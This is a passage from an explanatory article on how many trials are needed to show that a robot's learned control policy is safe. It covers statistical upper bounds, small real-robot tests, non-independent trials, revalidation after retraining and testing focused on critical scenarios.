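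A limit on CVaR also can't correct a cost that doesn't reflect severity. In these tests, each step within half a metre of an obstacle added 1 to the cost, and a collision ended the run. A robot that drove straight into a pillar could therefore have a lower cost than one that passed it slowly at 45 centimetres.

### How many safe trials are enough?

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without doing anything dangerous. The 95% upper bound on its true rate of danger is the value of $p$ for which

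$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For 300 trials, this gives 0.99%, so the robot could still act dangerously in about one of every hundred trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a dangerous act. At one minute per trial, that would take one robot running nonstop 5.7 years, or 100 robots three weeks. If one dangerous act occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

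Tests on real robots are far smaller. Each SPiDR policy had five trials on the race car and ten on the Go1. Even if all five race car trials succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%. The 500 Jackal runs are much more informative. They had about 40 collisions, so the true collision rate is probably between 6% and 11%, at least in that laboratory.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a robot makes 30 safe trips in each of ten kitchens, but its safety depends only on the kitchen's layout. The 300 trips then count as only ten trials, and the robot could still be dangerous in 26% of kitchens.

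Retraining the policy can change its behaviour, so the count has to start again. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proposes Dejavu, a method that tests each new policy before it replaces the current one. In three simulated tasks where the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic, Dejavu met its safety requirement over the whole series of replacements and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The closest competing method was also safe but hardly changed the original policy. The paper's analysis also suggests that each test may need more data when the simulation differs more from reality.

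Designers can run fewer trials by concentrating on difficult situations. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* suggests generating critical driving scenarios automatically as a first step towards better checks. Suppose the kitchen robot can only be dangerous when a child is within reach, which happens on 1% of trips. To show an overall rate below one in a million, the designer has to show a rate below one in 10,000 on those trips, which takes about 30,000 trials instead of 3 million. But this assumes the robot is never dangerous on the other 99% of trips, and testing that assumption to the same standard would again take about 3 million trials.
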